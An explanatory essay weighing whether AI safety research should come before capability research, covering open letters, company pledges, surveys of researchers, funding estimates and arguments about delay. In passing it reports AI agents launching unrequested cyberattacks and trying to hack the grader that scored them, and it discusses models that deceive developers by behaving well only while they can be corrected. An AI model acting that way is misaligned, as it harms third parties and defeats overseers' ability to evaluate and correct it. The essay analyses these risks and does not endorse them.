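# Should AI safety research take priority over advancing AI capabilities? The case and its critics

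## What exactly is in dispute?

People who build and study artificial intelligence disagree about how to divide their effort. Most AI research aims to make systems more capable, and a smaller share aims to keep them from causing serious harm. Since about 2010, a growing number of researchers have argued that safety research should come first, or at least should not fall behind, and in 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies joined them. Critics, several of whom build AI themselves, reply that the warnings are wrong, get in the way, or do more damage than the technology would. They tend to answer calls for more safety research as if they were calls to ban AI.

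### The terms

Capability research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it better, faster or more cheaply. One example is training a new language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to write longer programs with fewer mistakes than its predecessor. Another is using AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build the next ones, a cycle researchers call recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this cycle had started across the industry by about the summer of 2026.

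Safety research is work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, by misuse or by escaping human control. For example, Amodei describes an incident at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the grader that scored their performance. Finding out why the agents did this and how to train the next model not to do it is alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

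Alignment is only part of safety. A model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen is doing what its user intends, so safety work also includes building safeguards against such requests. Safety research sometimes overlaps with capability research too. For example, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. A superintelligence would be far more capable than people in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so the term also covers a future where people survive but never again run their own affairs.

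### The argument from 2010 to 2026

Around 2010 the best-known warnings came from the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Ben Goertzel, a critic who was building an AGI system called OpenCog and had once held the title of research director at the institute, summed up its researchers' view as the claim that anyone who built advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very likely bring about the end of the human race. He called this the "Scary Idea" and argued against it in an October 2010 essay carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The two sides kept talking. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with beliefs that Goertzel shared with Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's director, including that humanity was on a risky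 course in general.

The concern reached the mainstream of the field in January 2015, through an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced it on 11 January as a call to study how to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), eventually gathered more than 11,000 signatures. The signatories included Goertzel and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute. Yann LeCun, who then led Facebook's AI laboratory, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, also signed, though both later became critics of the warnings.

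Eight years later, the same institute asked for much more. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

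The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement, released on 30 May 2023, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. IT Brew (2023) reported more than 350 signers, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It noted that LeCun had not signed, although his fellow Turing Award winners Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had.

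The company heads went further on Saturday, 12 September 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, over nine hours, Amodei published an essay in favor of slowing down, Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed that the companies needed to "pace the frontier", and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Agreeing to this is easier than acting on it. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from President Donald Trump as obstacles.

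### More safety research, slower progress, or a stop

These texts contain three different proposals. The mildest is to give safety a larger share of the field's effort, which is all the signers of the 2015 open letter asked for. They recommended "expanded research" into making increasingly capable systems do what people want, and attached a document of research directions ranging from computer security to economics, law and philosophy. They did not ask anyone to slow down, which helps explain why a chip maker could sign. They assumed capabilities would keep growing, called the potential benefits huge, and thought an end to disease and poverty conceivable.

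Whether giving safety a larger share of researchers slows capability research depends on where the added safety researchers come from. A hypothetical company has 1,000 researchers, 50 of them (5%) in safety and 950 in capabilities. If it hires 100 more safety researchers, safety's share rises to 150 out of 1,100, or about 14%, and the capability staff stays at 950. If it instead moves 100 capability researchers to safety, the share rises to 15%, but the capability staff drops to 850 and their work probably slows a little. The same applies to computing power, which companies can rarely expand at will. So when the pool is fixed, the mildest proposal starts to become the next one, though most of its supporters in 2015 do not seem to have intended that.

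The next proposal, usually called pacing in 2026, is to deliberately slow the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. For Amodei, this means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman propose to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This would restrict the level of capability more than the speed of progress, although a company close to the limit would have to slow down.

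The last proposal is to stop, and calls to stop differ enormously in scope. The 2023 letter proposed a narrow pause, covering only training runs for systems beyond GPT-4, and its signers wrote that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, with a government moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The laboratories were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The signers also wanted researchers to turn to making existing systems safer and easier to interpret, and wanted public money for technical safety research, so the letter included the mild proposal too.

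In a 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would have no end date and would stay until there was both a broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Berkowitz reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for something similar in Congress, with a forced pause and a law against the most advanced AI.

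People who want to stop AI development can be as scornful of slowing it as any company. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who signed the 2023 letter, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and he advises stopping the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he recalls that he first likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h, then corrected the figure to 85 when he saw the details.

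The extinction statement does not endorse any of these proposals in particular. Its signers agreed on how much the risk matters but left open what to do about it, so a signature is poor evidence that the signer wants AI development to slow down, let alone stop.

Amodei is the clearest case of someone who could accept more safety research and reject the rest. He had worked on AI's risks since 2016, he says Anthropic has always put a substantial fraction of its efforts into addressing them, and he signed the extinction statement. Yet looking back in 2026, he wrote that slowing or pausing AI in 2023 "made little sense back then". He argued that the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so safety researchers would have had little to study in the time they gained. He now supports slowing because he thinks newer models are worth studying,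 but he still opposes stopping, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

Each stronger proposal requires a person to believe more. Someone who wants a larger share for safety need only think that additional safety research would do some good. Someone who wants a slowdown must also think that researchers will put the extra time to use, and that less careful rivals will not simply take the lead. Someone who wants a stop must also believe that even careful progress is too dangerous to continue for now, and a stop would need some means of making everyone comply.

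### What the critics object to

The objections need the same sorting. One is that the danger is not real, and a weaker version is that it is real but unlikely. Goertzel granted in 2010 that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity, but he denied that anyone had shown this to be probable. If there is no danger, all three proposals lose most of their point, at least as far as they rest on preventing catastrophe. If the danger is merely small, a stop looks hard to justify, but a modest research program may still be a worthwhile precaution.

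Another objection, about method, is that the warnings hinder necessary work, including the work that would make AI safe. People who take the danger seriously can hold this view too. Goertzel called the ethics of AGI a very important problem, but he doubted that theory alone would solve it. He expected researchers to learn more by building early, limited systems and studying how they behave. Somebody who agrees will resist slowing or stopping AI development and will have little patience with safety research that never involves a working system. But the objection gives no reason to oppose more safety experiments on real systems.

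Another objection is that fear of AI will do more harm than the technology itself, because delaying a useful technology also delays its benefits, and lives or welfare are lost in the meantime. People die every day of diseases that advanced AI might help to cure. The objection holds even if AI is dangerous, as long as the danger is smaller than the loss from waiting. It is a much stronger argument against a long halt than against a short delay or a larger safety budget. The other side accepts that the loss is real. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. The two sides disagree about how much harm a delay would cause and how much it would prevent, and nobody can measure either directly.

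On the day of the announcements in September 2026, David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that a slowdown in America would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. Amodei accepts much of this argument. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Berkowitz reports that Sacks also suggested the companies might be seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor the firms they are supposed to restrain. That charge is a reason to check the companies' claims against evidence from people with less to gain, but it cannot settle whether the danger exists, since a self-interested warning may still be correct.

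## How much effort goes into safety now, and do researchers think it is enough?

Whether safety should get a larger share of the field's effort depends partly on its current share, which nobody knows exactly. People have counted papers, staff, money and computing power, and every count depends on what is included as safety research, but the published estimates of the share are all small. Most AI researchers who answer surveys want safety research prioritized more than it is today, but they have seldom been asked whether it should come ahead of capability research.

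### Papers

The easiest way to measure effort on AI safety is to count papers. In a 2024 *Science* article, Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors estimated that 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research, put the share at about 2% for 2017 to 2022, or roughly 30,000 papers. That count ends around the time ChatGPT was released, so it is a poor guide to 2026.

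*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) provides the best count for the companies that build the most advanced models. The researchers searched for every paper that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80, or between two and three a month for the three companies combined. They did not count the companies' other papers, so we can't tell from their work what percentage were about safety.

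Of the 80 papers, 31 were about human feedback, meaning better ways to train a model on people's judgments of its answers. Another 19 were about interpretability (working out what the numbers inside a model represent), 10 about keeping models reliable in unusual situations, and 9 about testing models for dangerous abilities. The researchers found no papers on limiting the damage from a model that might be working against its developers, or on the risks that arise when AI systems interact.

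How many of the 80 papers count as safety research is debatable. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful. Someone who counts only work without an obvious commercial use might exclude all 31 papers on it, leaving 49. A broader definition would include work that Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out, such as protecting models from theft or using AI to strengthen computer security.

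The count probably also misses some work that everyone would call safety research. Companies have reasons not to publish a safety result, for instance when it would help a competitor or show attackers which defenses to get around. The search can also miss papers. Delaney and colleagues found part of their sample by searching titles for particular words, and they had to correct an earlier version because faulty code had thrown out relevant papers.

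### People and money

The safety field used to be tiny. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a July 2017 interview in which Amodei said the safety team at OpenAI, where he then worked, consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person due to join in a few weeks. The independent analyst Stephen McAleese estimated that by 2025 about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety around the world, roughly 600 of them on technical research and the rest on policy and similar work. He added up the estimated staff of organizations that work on safety, so he could easily have missed university researchers who study, say, the reliability of image recognition but never call it safety.

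For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found 165,226 authors who had posted a paper in four AI-related categories of a large preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024. As a rough comparison, McAleese's 600 technical safety researchers amount to about one for every 275 authors. The share of safety researchers among full-time AI researchers must be higher, because the count includes students, and scientists from other fields who used AI once. But even if only one author in ten were a full-time AI researcher, technical safety researchers would still make up less than 4% of them.

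Safety funding is also modest by the industry's standards. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest private funder, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. That July, the British government's AI Security Institute and its partners announced a £15 million fund for alignment. Delaney and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the leading developers' models each took tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing power to train. Open Philanthropy's $40 million would therefore have paid for the computing behind perhaps one such model, or a few of the cheaper ones. These figures are for single programs, not the whole field, and exclude what the companies spend on their own safety teams, which may well be more.

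For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 specialist researchers, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Each rated research areas they knew, from a list of 105, on two scales from 1 to 5. They rated whether solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage, and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress.

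All but one of the 53 raters gave at least one area a score of 4 or more on both scales. Nine raters gave monitoring AI agents high averages, 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for progress. The top-ranked area, predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow, had only three or four raters, so its exact rank means little. Eight areas seemed important but too big for $10 million, including securing the chips and networks that models run on and understanding how models reason internally.

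These specialists were rating fields they worked in, and researchers seldom consider their own subject a poor use of money, so the ranking is more useful for showing where the gaps are. Research on how AI systems interact also scored consistently well, yet Delaney and colleagues had found no safety papers on it from the three companies up to mid-2024. O'Brien and colleagues called the field's funding "inadequate relative to the scale and urgency of the problem", a judgment that depends as much on how serious they think the danger is as on the size of the budget.

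### Computing power, and the targets people have named

The share of a company's staff who work on safety can be a misleading guide to the share of its budget that goes to safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites a February 2026 finding by Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI that computing power accounts for most of what AI companies spend. A hypothetical company might spend 60% of its budget on computing power and 40% on staff. If a tenth of its staff work on safety but they get only 2% of the computing power, safety receives about 5% of the budget, half its share of the staff.

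Companies often describe their safety effort in terms too vague to check. Amodei has said that Anthropic has always put a "substantial fraction" of its efforts into AI's risks, which could mean 10% or 40%, and could refer to people, money or chips.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the next four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike were to lead the work with a new "superalignment" team. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote as he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never supplied the promised amount and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

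OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of all it would ever use, so even keeping the promise in full would have meant less than many people thought. If the company's computing power had grown tenfold over the four years, the promised amount would have been 2% of the total by the end.

Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors set the best-known target for the whole field in a *Science* article. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Nobody can say precisely how far the field is from that target, partly because "ethical use" includes work that the counts above exclude.

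Suppose that safety gets 2% of the funding now, the same as its estimated share of papers. To raise that to a third without cutting anything else, funders would have to multiply safety spending by about 25. If the total budget stayed fixed, safety spending would rise about 17-fold and everything else would lose nearly a third of its money. This would surely slow capability research. Either way, safety would still get only half as much as everything else combined, so people can ask for an enormous increase in safety research without asking for more of it than capability research.

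### What researchers say about "more"

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, conducts the longest-running survey of opinion in the field. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 round, whose participants had all published at leading AI conferences and journals. Alexander reports that 72% of them wanted safety research to have a higher priority, and that most were academics with no company affiliation.

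AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers with nearly the same questions since 2016. In one of them, respondents say how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with how much it does now, from "much less" to "much more". Recent rounds have defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its capabilities, with examples that include reducing bias and researching policy as well as existential risk. A researcher who worries about unfair hiring software but dismisses the risk of extinction could therefore answer "more".

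| Round | Respondents | Want safety research prioritized more |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | about 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 72% |

The 2023 figure comes secondhand from DailyAI, a news site. Nearly all of the rise came between 2016 and 2022, well before most of the events that made AI safety a political subject. AI Impacts sends most of its questions to only a random portion of respondents, so the 72% may be based on far fewer than 1,580 answers. If half of them saw the question, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, and the rise since 2022 could be chance. But respondents compare the amount of safety research they want with the amount that exists at the time. If safety research grew between 2022 and 2024, a steady 70% or so means that they want a higher level than before.

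The answers don't show how much more safety research people want. A researcher who would like safety's share of AI papers to rise from 2% to 4% answers "more", and so does one who wants it to reach a third, or two thirds. The question also doesn't specify what, if anything, should shrink to make room, so someone can answer "more" while hoping that capability research grows even faster. The 72% is therefore good evidence of support for the mildest of the three proposals, a larger share for safety, but almost no evidence of how many researchers would put safety ahead of capabilities, or slow down to let safety catch up.

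O'Donovan and colleagues summarize a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, that offered the closest thing to a direct choice between safety and capabilities. In it, 77% gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to the direct pursuit of AGI. Because the alternative was AGI and not capability research in general, the result doesn't show that 77% favored safety over capabilities. Work on a better tumor detector, for example, would count as capability research, and the detector could also have an excellent balance of risks and benefits. In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and many of them may have rejected its pursuit because they considered it a dead end.

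Researchers can expect AI to turn out well and still want more safety research to guard against the chance that it doesn't. In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, 68% of researchers thought that good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

### Who answers the surveys

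For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers and got answers from 15% of those it reached, according to its *FAQ*. Of those who answered, 70% favored more safety research. The people who didn't answer could overturn that majority, but only if their views differed a lot from those of respondents. Their support would have to be below about 46%.

AI Impacts has tried to avoid overrepresenting worried people in its surveys. It told invitees only that the topic was the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk, and it paid participants. About 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey, so few people quit when asked about extinction. Grace's team also found that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent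 loss of control over the future, the same as the whole group.

This is persuasive evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the 5%. It is less conclusive for the question about priorities, because respondents with no strong view on extinction could still differ from non-respondents on how research money should be spent. AI Impacts found that women answered the 2023 survey at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also answered less often and were more worried than average.

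The wording has drawn at least as much criticism as the sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that asking people to put a probability on extinction itself promotes the idea. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and point out that it focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts does not claim that the estimates are reliable forecasts, but argues that they disprove the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording, and in 2024, by Alexander's account, more than half did. The 2023 range is a reason not to rely on any single figure. But the criticism applies much less to the question about research priorities, which does not ask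 for a prediction.

### Surveys that asked something else

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of answers were about existential risk, and another 4% were about alignment and control. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by other kinds of misuse, misinformation and job losses. Most respondents (87%) thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

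The team concludes that most AI researchers see AI as a normal technology, and offers its result as a corrective to the emphasis on extinction. The survey shows that extinction is rarely researchers' main worry, but not that they think the risk is negligible, since each person could name only one main worry. Preventing malicious use is also a large part of safety research as AI companies practice it. Adding it to alignment and existential risk brings the total to nearly 18%, or slightly less if some answers fell under more than one heading.

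O'Donovan and colleagues published their survey in March 2026 but collected the answers in June and July 2024, when AI agents could do much less than they can now. Of the 99,516 people they invited, 7.6% started the survey, and the analysis covered about 4% after the team excluded a fifth of the completed responses. AI Impacts has used that 4% to argue that its own survey is more representative. Neither response rate is high, though, and the two surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest, since 72% of researchers could want more safety research while 3% name extinction as their greatest worry.

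*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and reported that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read them, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers spoke to 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. A group of 25 is too small to represent the field. The risk they described comes directly from capability research, so anyone who fears it has a reason to care about the pace of that research as well as the budget for safety.

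By late 2026, surveys had begun to cover the pace of AI development. In one of them, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). This goes well beyond wanting more safety research, though the majority may include both people who would accept a few months' delay and people who want a permanent ban.

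## Why might safety work need to come first?

Someone can want more safety research just because the field is small. Wanting it to come first takes an argument about timing, namely that some safety work is only useful if researchers finish it before AI systems become dangerous. The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems able to cause a catastrophe may arrive before anyone knows how to make them safe.
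2. Some failures would be permanent, which leaves no chance to learn from them and try again.
3. Some safety work has to happen in sequence, so researchers can't rush it at the end.
4. AI companies would bear only part of the harm they might cause, so they invest too little in preventing it.
5. An extra researcher adds more in a field where few people work, and few people work on safety.

A person can accept some of these arguments and reject others. For example, someone who thinks every AI failure will be repairable may still believe that companies spend too little on safety, but has much less reason to insist that the work happen in advance.

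### Could dangerous systems arrive before safe ones?

McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that building a safe superintelligence requires both making a machine that capable and aligning it. A team that ignores alignment has less to do, so in a race it is more likely to finish first. He cites nuclear fusion as a precedent, since physicists had hydrogen bombs in the 1950s but still could not generate electricity from controlled fusion when he wrote.

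The fusion comparison is weak, because a fusion power station is a different machine from a bomb, with harder physics, rather than a bomb with safety features added. The early internet is a closer match. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) points out that engineers designed many early internet protocols (the rules by which computers exchange data) without security in mind, and that the internet is still far less secure than it could have been. The early version was useful enough to spread, and engineers have had to patch it ever since.

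Commercial pressure should narrow the gap between capability and safety, but mostly for failures that customers notice. A chatbot that ignores its users is hard to sell, so companies have to solve part of the alignment problem. They have less commercial incentive to prevent rare failures, or ones that would only show up in systems much more capable than today's.

AI systems that help build their successors could widen or narrow the gap between capability and safety research. If they speed up both equally, dangerous systems will arrive sooner, but with the same amount of safety work done. AI may well speed up capability research more, because it is usually easier to check whether a new model writes better programs than whether it would behave well in a situation too dangerous to test.

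### Would a failure be permanent?

People learned to manage car crashes, epidemics and industrial accidents largely by trial and error. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this method cannot work for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it, so people have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it.

Hendrycks and Mazeika put the same point in terms of reliability, which they count in nines. A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. A civilization with a 1% risk of permanent catastrophe each year will last 100 years on average, and one more nine extends that to 1,000 years. So extra reliability stays valuable well beyond the level that is good enough for most products, such as cars or phones. This doesn't justify spending unlimited money and time on it, since both could also save lives in other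 ways.

Critics can reply that AI failures so far have been recoverable. Developers can shut a model down, study what went wrong and retrain it. The OpenAI agents that attacked targets nobody had chosen did not cause a global catastrophe, and researchers could investigate the incident. If AI systems improve gradually, small accidents should give warning of larger ones.

Learning by trial and error can work for accidents and many kinds of misuse, where a small failure resembles a large one. It works less well for deception. A system with harmful goals might behave well for as long as its developers could still correct it, so its good behavior would be weak evidence of what it would do with more power. It is uncertain whether future systems will be like this, but trial and error would be a poor way to find out.

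The concern about permanent losses is also a reason not to stop AI development forever. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential disaster too. A delay of a few years has real drawbacks, but it is not an existential disaster.

### Can researchers catch up at the end?

Suppose a team wants a test that reveals whether a model is deceiving its developers. The team has to design the test, train models to beat it, find out how they succeed, and design a better one. Each round depends on the result of the last, so ten teams can't do ten rounds at once. Newcomers also need time to learn the subject before they can contribute much.

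There is a serious argument for waiting, though. McAleese notes that alignment research becomes more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system. People who worked on AGI safety in 2010 could not have known that the leading systems would be language models trained on text from the internet, and some of their work turned out not to apply. He also thinks many researchers can work on separate parts of the problem at once, which would make a late effort more productive than the deception example suggests.

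Each consideration probably applies to a different kind of work. Training researchers, securing computers and learning how to evaluate a model don't depend much on the design of the final system, so delaying them gains little. Work on the details of a particular design may have to wait until that design exists. The premise therefore supports starting some safety work early, but it doesn't show that all safety work should come before further capability research.

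### Do companies underinvest in safety?

A hypothetical company worth $1 trillion is about to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion. If a precaution that removes the risk costs $5 billion, it is worth buying for the world's sake, but shareholders would lose money on it.

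Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Bostrom makes the related point that reducing existential risk benefits everyone, including people who paid nothing for it, so markets may provide too little risk reduction. Competition makes this worse. Hendrycks and Mazeika list pressure from rivals among the reasons teams cut corners on safety or ignore troubling signs.

Executives have a personal stake in avoiding human extinction, since they and their families would die too. But an executive who expects a rival to take the same risk anyway may see little point in holding back.

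A better objection is that companies also receive only part of the benefit of their inventions. If a model helps to cure a disease, patients gain far more than the model's developer earns. Companies could therefore be underinvesting in useful capabilities for the same reason they underinvest in safety. To decide which kind of research needs more support, one has to compare the harm that companies ignore with the benefits they fail to collect.

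*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* simulates a technology race in which developers choose between safe and fast development. In the simulations, unsafe development benefits the whole population when the risk of disaster is low compared with the speed gained, and very effective punishment can then suppress innovation too much. So the premise is strongest for the most dangerous systems and is a poor argument for burdening every use of AI.

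### Does an extra researcher do more in safety?

Adding 100 people to the roughly 1,100 in McAleese's 2025 count would increase the safety field by about 9%, while adding them to a capability field of 20,000 would increase it by only 0.5%. If the same percentage increase in staff brings similar progress in both fields, moving a person from capability research to safety research would speed up safety research much more than it would slow capability research.

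But a field can be small because it has little useful work to do. Hardly anybody works on perpetual motion machines, and an extra researcher would add nothing. A small field may also lack enough experienced people to supervise many new recruits at once. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues is modest evidence that safety research does have useful work to do, since nearly all the specialists saw work that more money could pay for. Basic problems, such as how to monitor AI agents, also remain unsolved.

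### Differential technological development

The policy these premises support is older than modern AI. In 2002, Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" for slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because some country or company would go ahead, but that people could still influence the order in which technologies arrived. For example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to be developed as early as possible, and biological weapons as late as possible.

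In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a tool for governments and funders. They modeled it on climate policy, where support for low-emission technologies has reduced the harm from fossil fuels. They distinguish four types of technology, illustrated by the examples below.

| Type | What it does | Climate example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
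| Risk-increasing | Causes harm or could cause a catastrophe | Coal power station | Model that can help design a pathogen |
| Safety | Changes the risky technology to make it less harmful | Carbon capture at the power station | Training that makes the model refuse such requests |
| Defensive | Reduces the damage without changing the risky technology | Sea wall | Early detection of new diseases |
| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Solar panels | Narrow system that only designs vaccines |

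AI safety research as AI companies practice it mostly falls in the "safety" row. So a government could follow the policy without involving AI companies, for example by paying for disease detection. That would help against misuse but do little about a system that escapes human control.

The policy depends on people being able to tell in advance which technologies are dangerous. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) doubts that they can do this reliably. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country with a good one may feel freer to attack first. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or let companies and governments control their users. Nielsen reports that well-informed people often disagree about the same technology, with some calling it "obviously" defensive and others "obviously" offensive.

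The most embarrassing example is superintelligence itself. When Bostrom introduced the policy, he listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it could help reduce other dangers, particularly from tiny self-replicating machines. He acknowledged that it had its own dangers, but thought people would have to face them eventually. Nielsen suspects few people would now class work on superintelligence as protective.

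The policy can still be useful. Nielsen agrees that the classification is often reasonably clear for technologies that already exist, such as flame-retardant building materials. Classifying a method for catching AI agents that break into computers is closer to that case than to guessing about technology 50 years from now. But some safety methods also make AI more capable, so funders should check what a project does in practice instead of trusting its label. Sandbrink and colleagues first proposed differential development as a principle, but in a revised version they more cautiously called it "one lens" for finding options that people should then judge more broadly.

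### When does delay reduce the risk?

The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* distinguishes two kinds of risk, which helps in deciding when delay is worthwhile. A state risk accumulates for as long as people remain in a situation. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit Earth in the next 20 years than in the next ten. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from a change, such as switching on the first superintelligence, and people face it once, however long they wait.

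Waiting doesn't by itself make the transition safer. If researchers spend ten extra years learning nothing about alignment, they will face the same danger at the end. Meanwhile, other risks keep accumulating, including some that a safe superintelligence might have removed. Delay reduces total risk only if the transition becomes safer faster than those other risks accumulate.

McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. He put the combined risk from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage at about 0.003% a year, using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. On these figures, delaying superintelligence by a year removes roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds.

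Humanity has to survive both the wait and the transition. If a year's delay raises the chance of surviving the transition from 50% to 51%, the delay is worthwhile unless other dangers pose a risk of more than about 2% during that year. The main ones are engineered pandemics and other future technologies. Ord's estimates for these add up to about 8% over the century, or about 0.08% a year if the risk is evenly spread, which is far below 2%. McAleese is more cautious, because such dangers may arrive suddenly with a new invention, and because an aligned superintelligence might prevent them if it came first.

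McAleese's result depends mostly on his guess about how much each year of alignment research lowers the risk. If a year of work lowered it by only 0.01 percentage points, delay would make things worse, because a year of waiting adds 0.08%. Even if each year lowered the risk by a full point, four years of work would only bring it down from 50% to 46%. Someone who believes his figures should therefore want much faster safety research as well as more time for it.

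In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make the most careful case against slowing technology in general. They begin with dangers that depend on a society's level of technology. If a society spends 50 years at a dangerous level with a 0.2% annual risk of catastrophe, it has about a 90% chance of surviving them. If it gets through in 25 years, the chance is about 95%. Stopping at the dangerous level is the worst choice, because a catastrophe will happen eventually. Faster growth also makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety.

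The gain from faster development can be modest. In one of their examples, skipping ten years of technological development raises the chance of long-term survival by less than one percentage point, from a baseline of about 65%.

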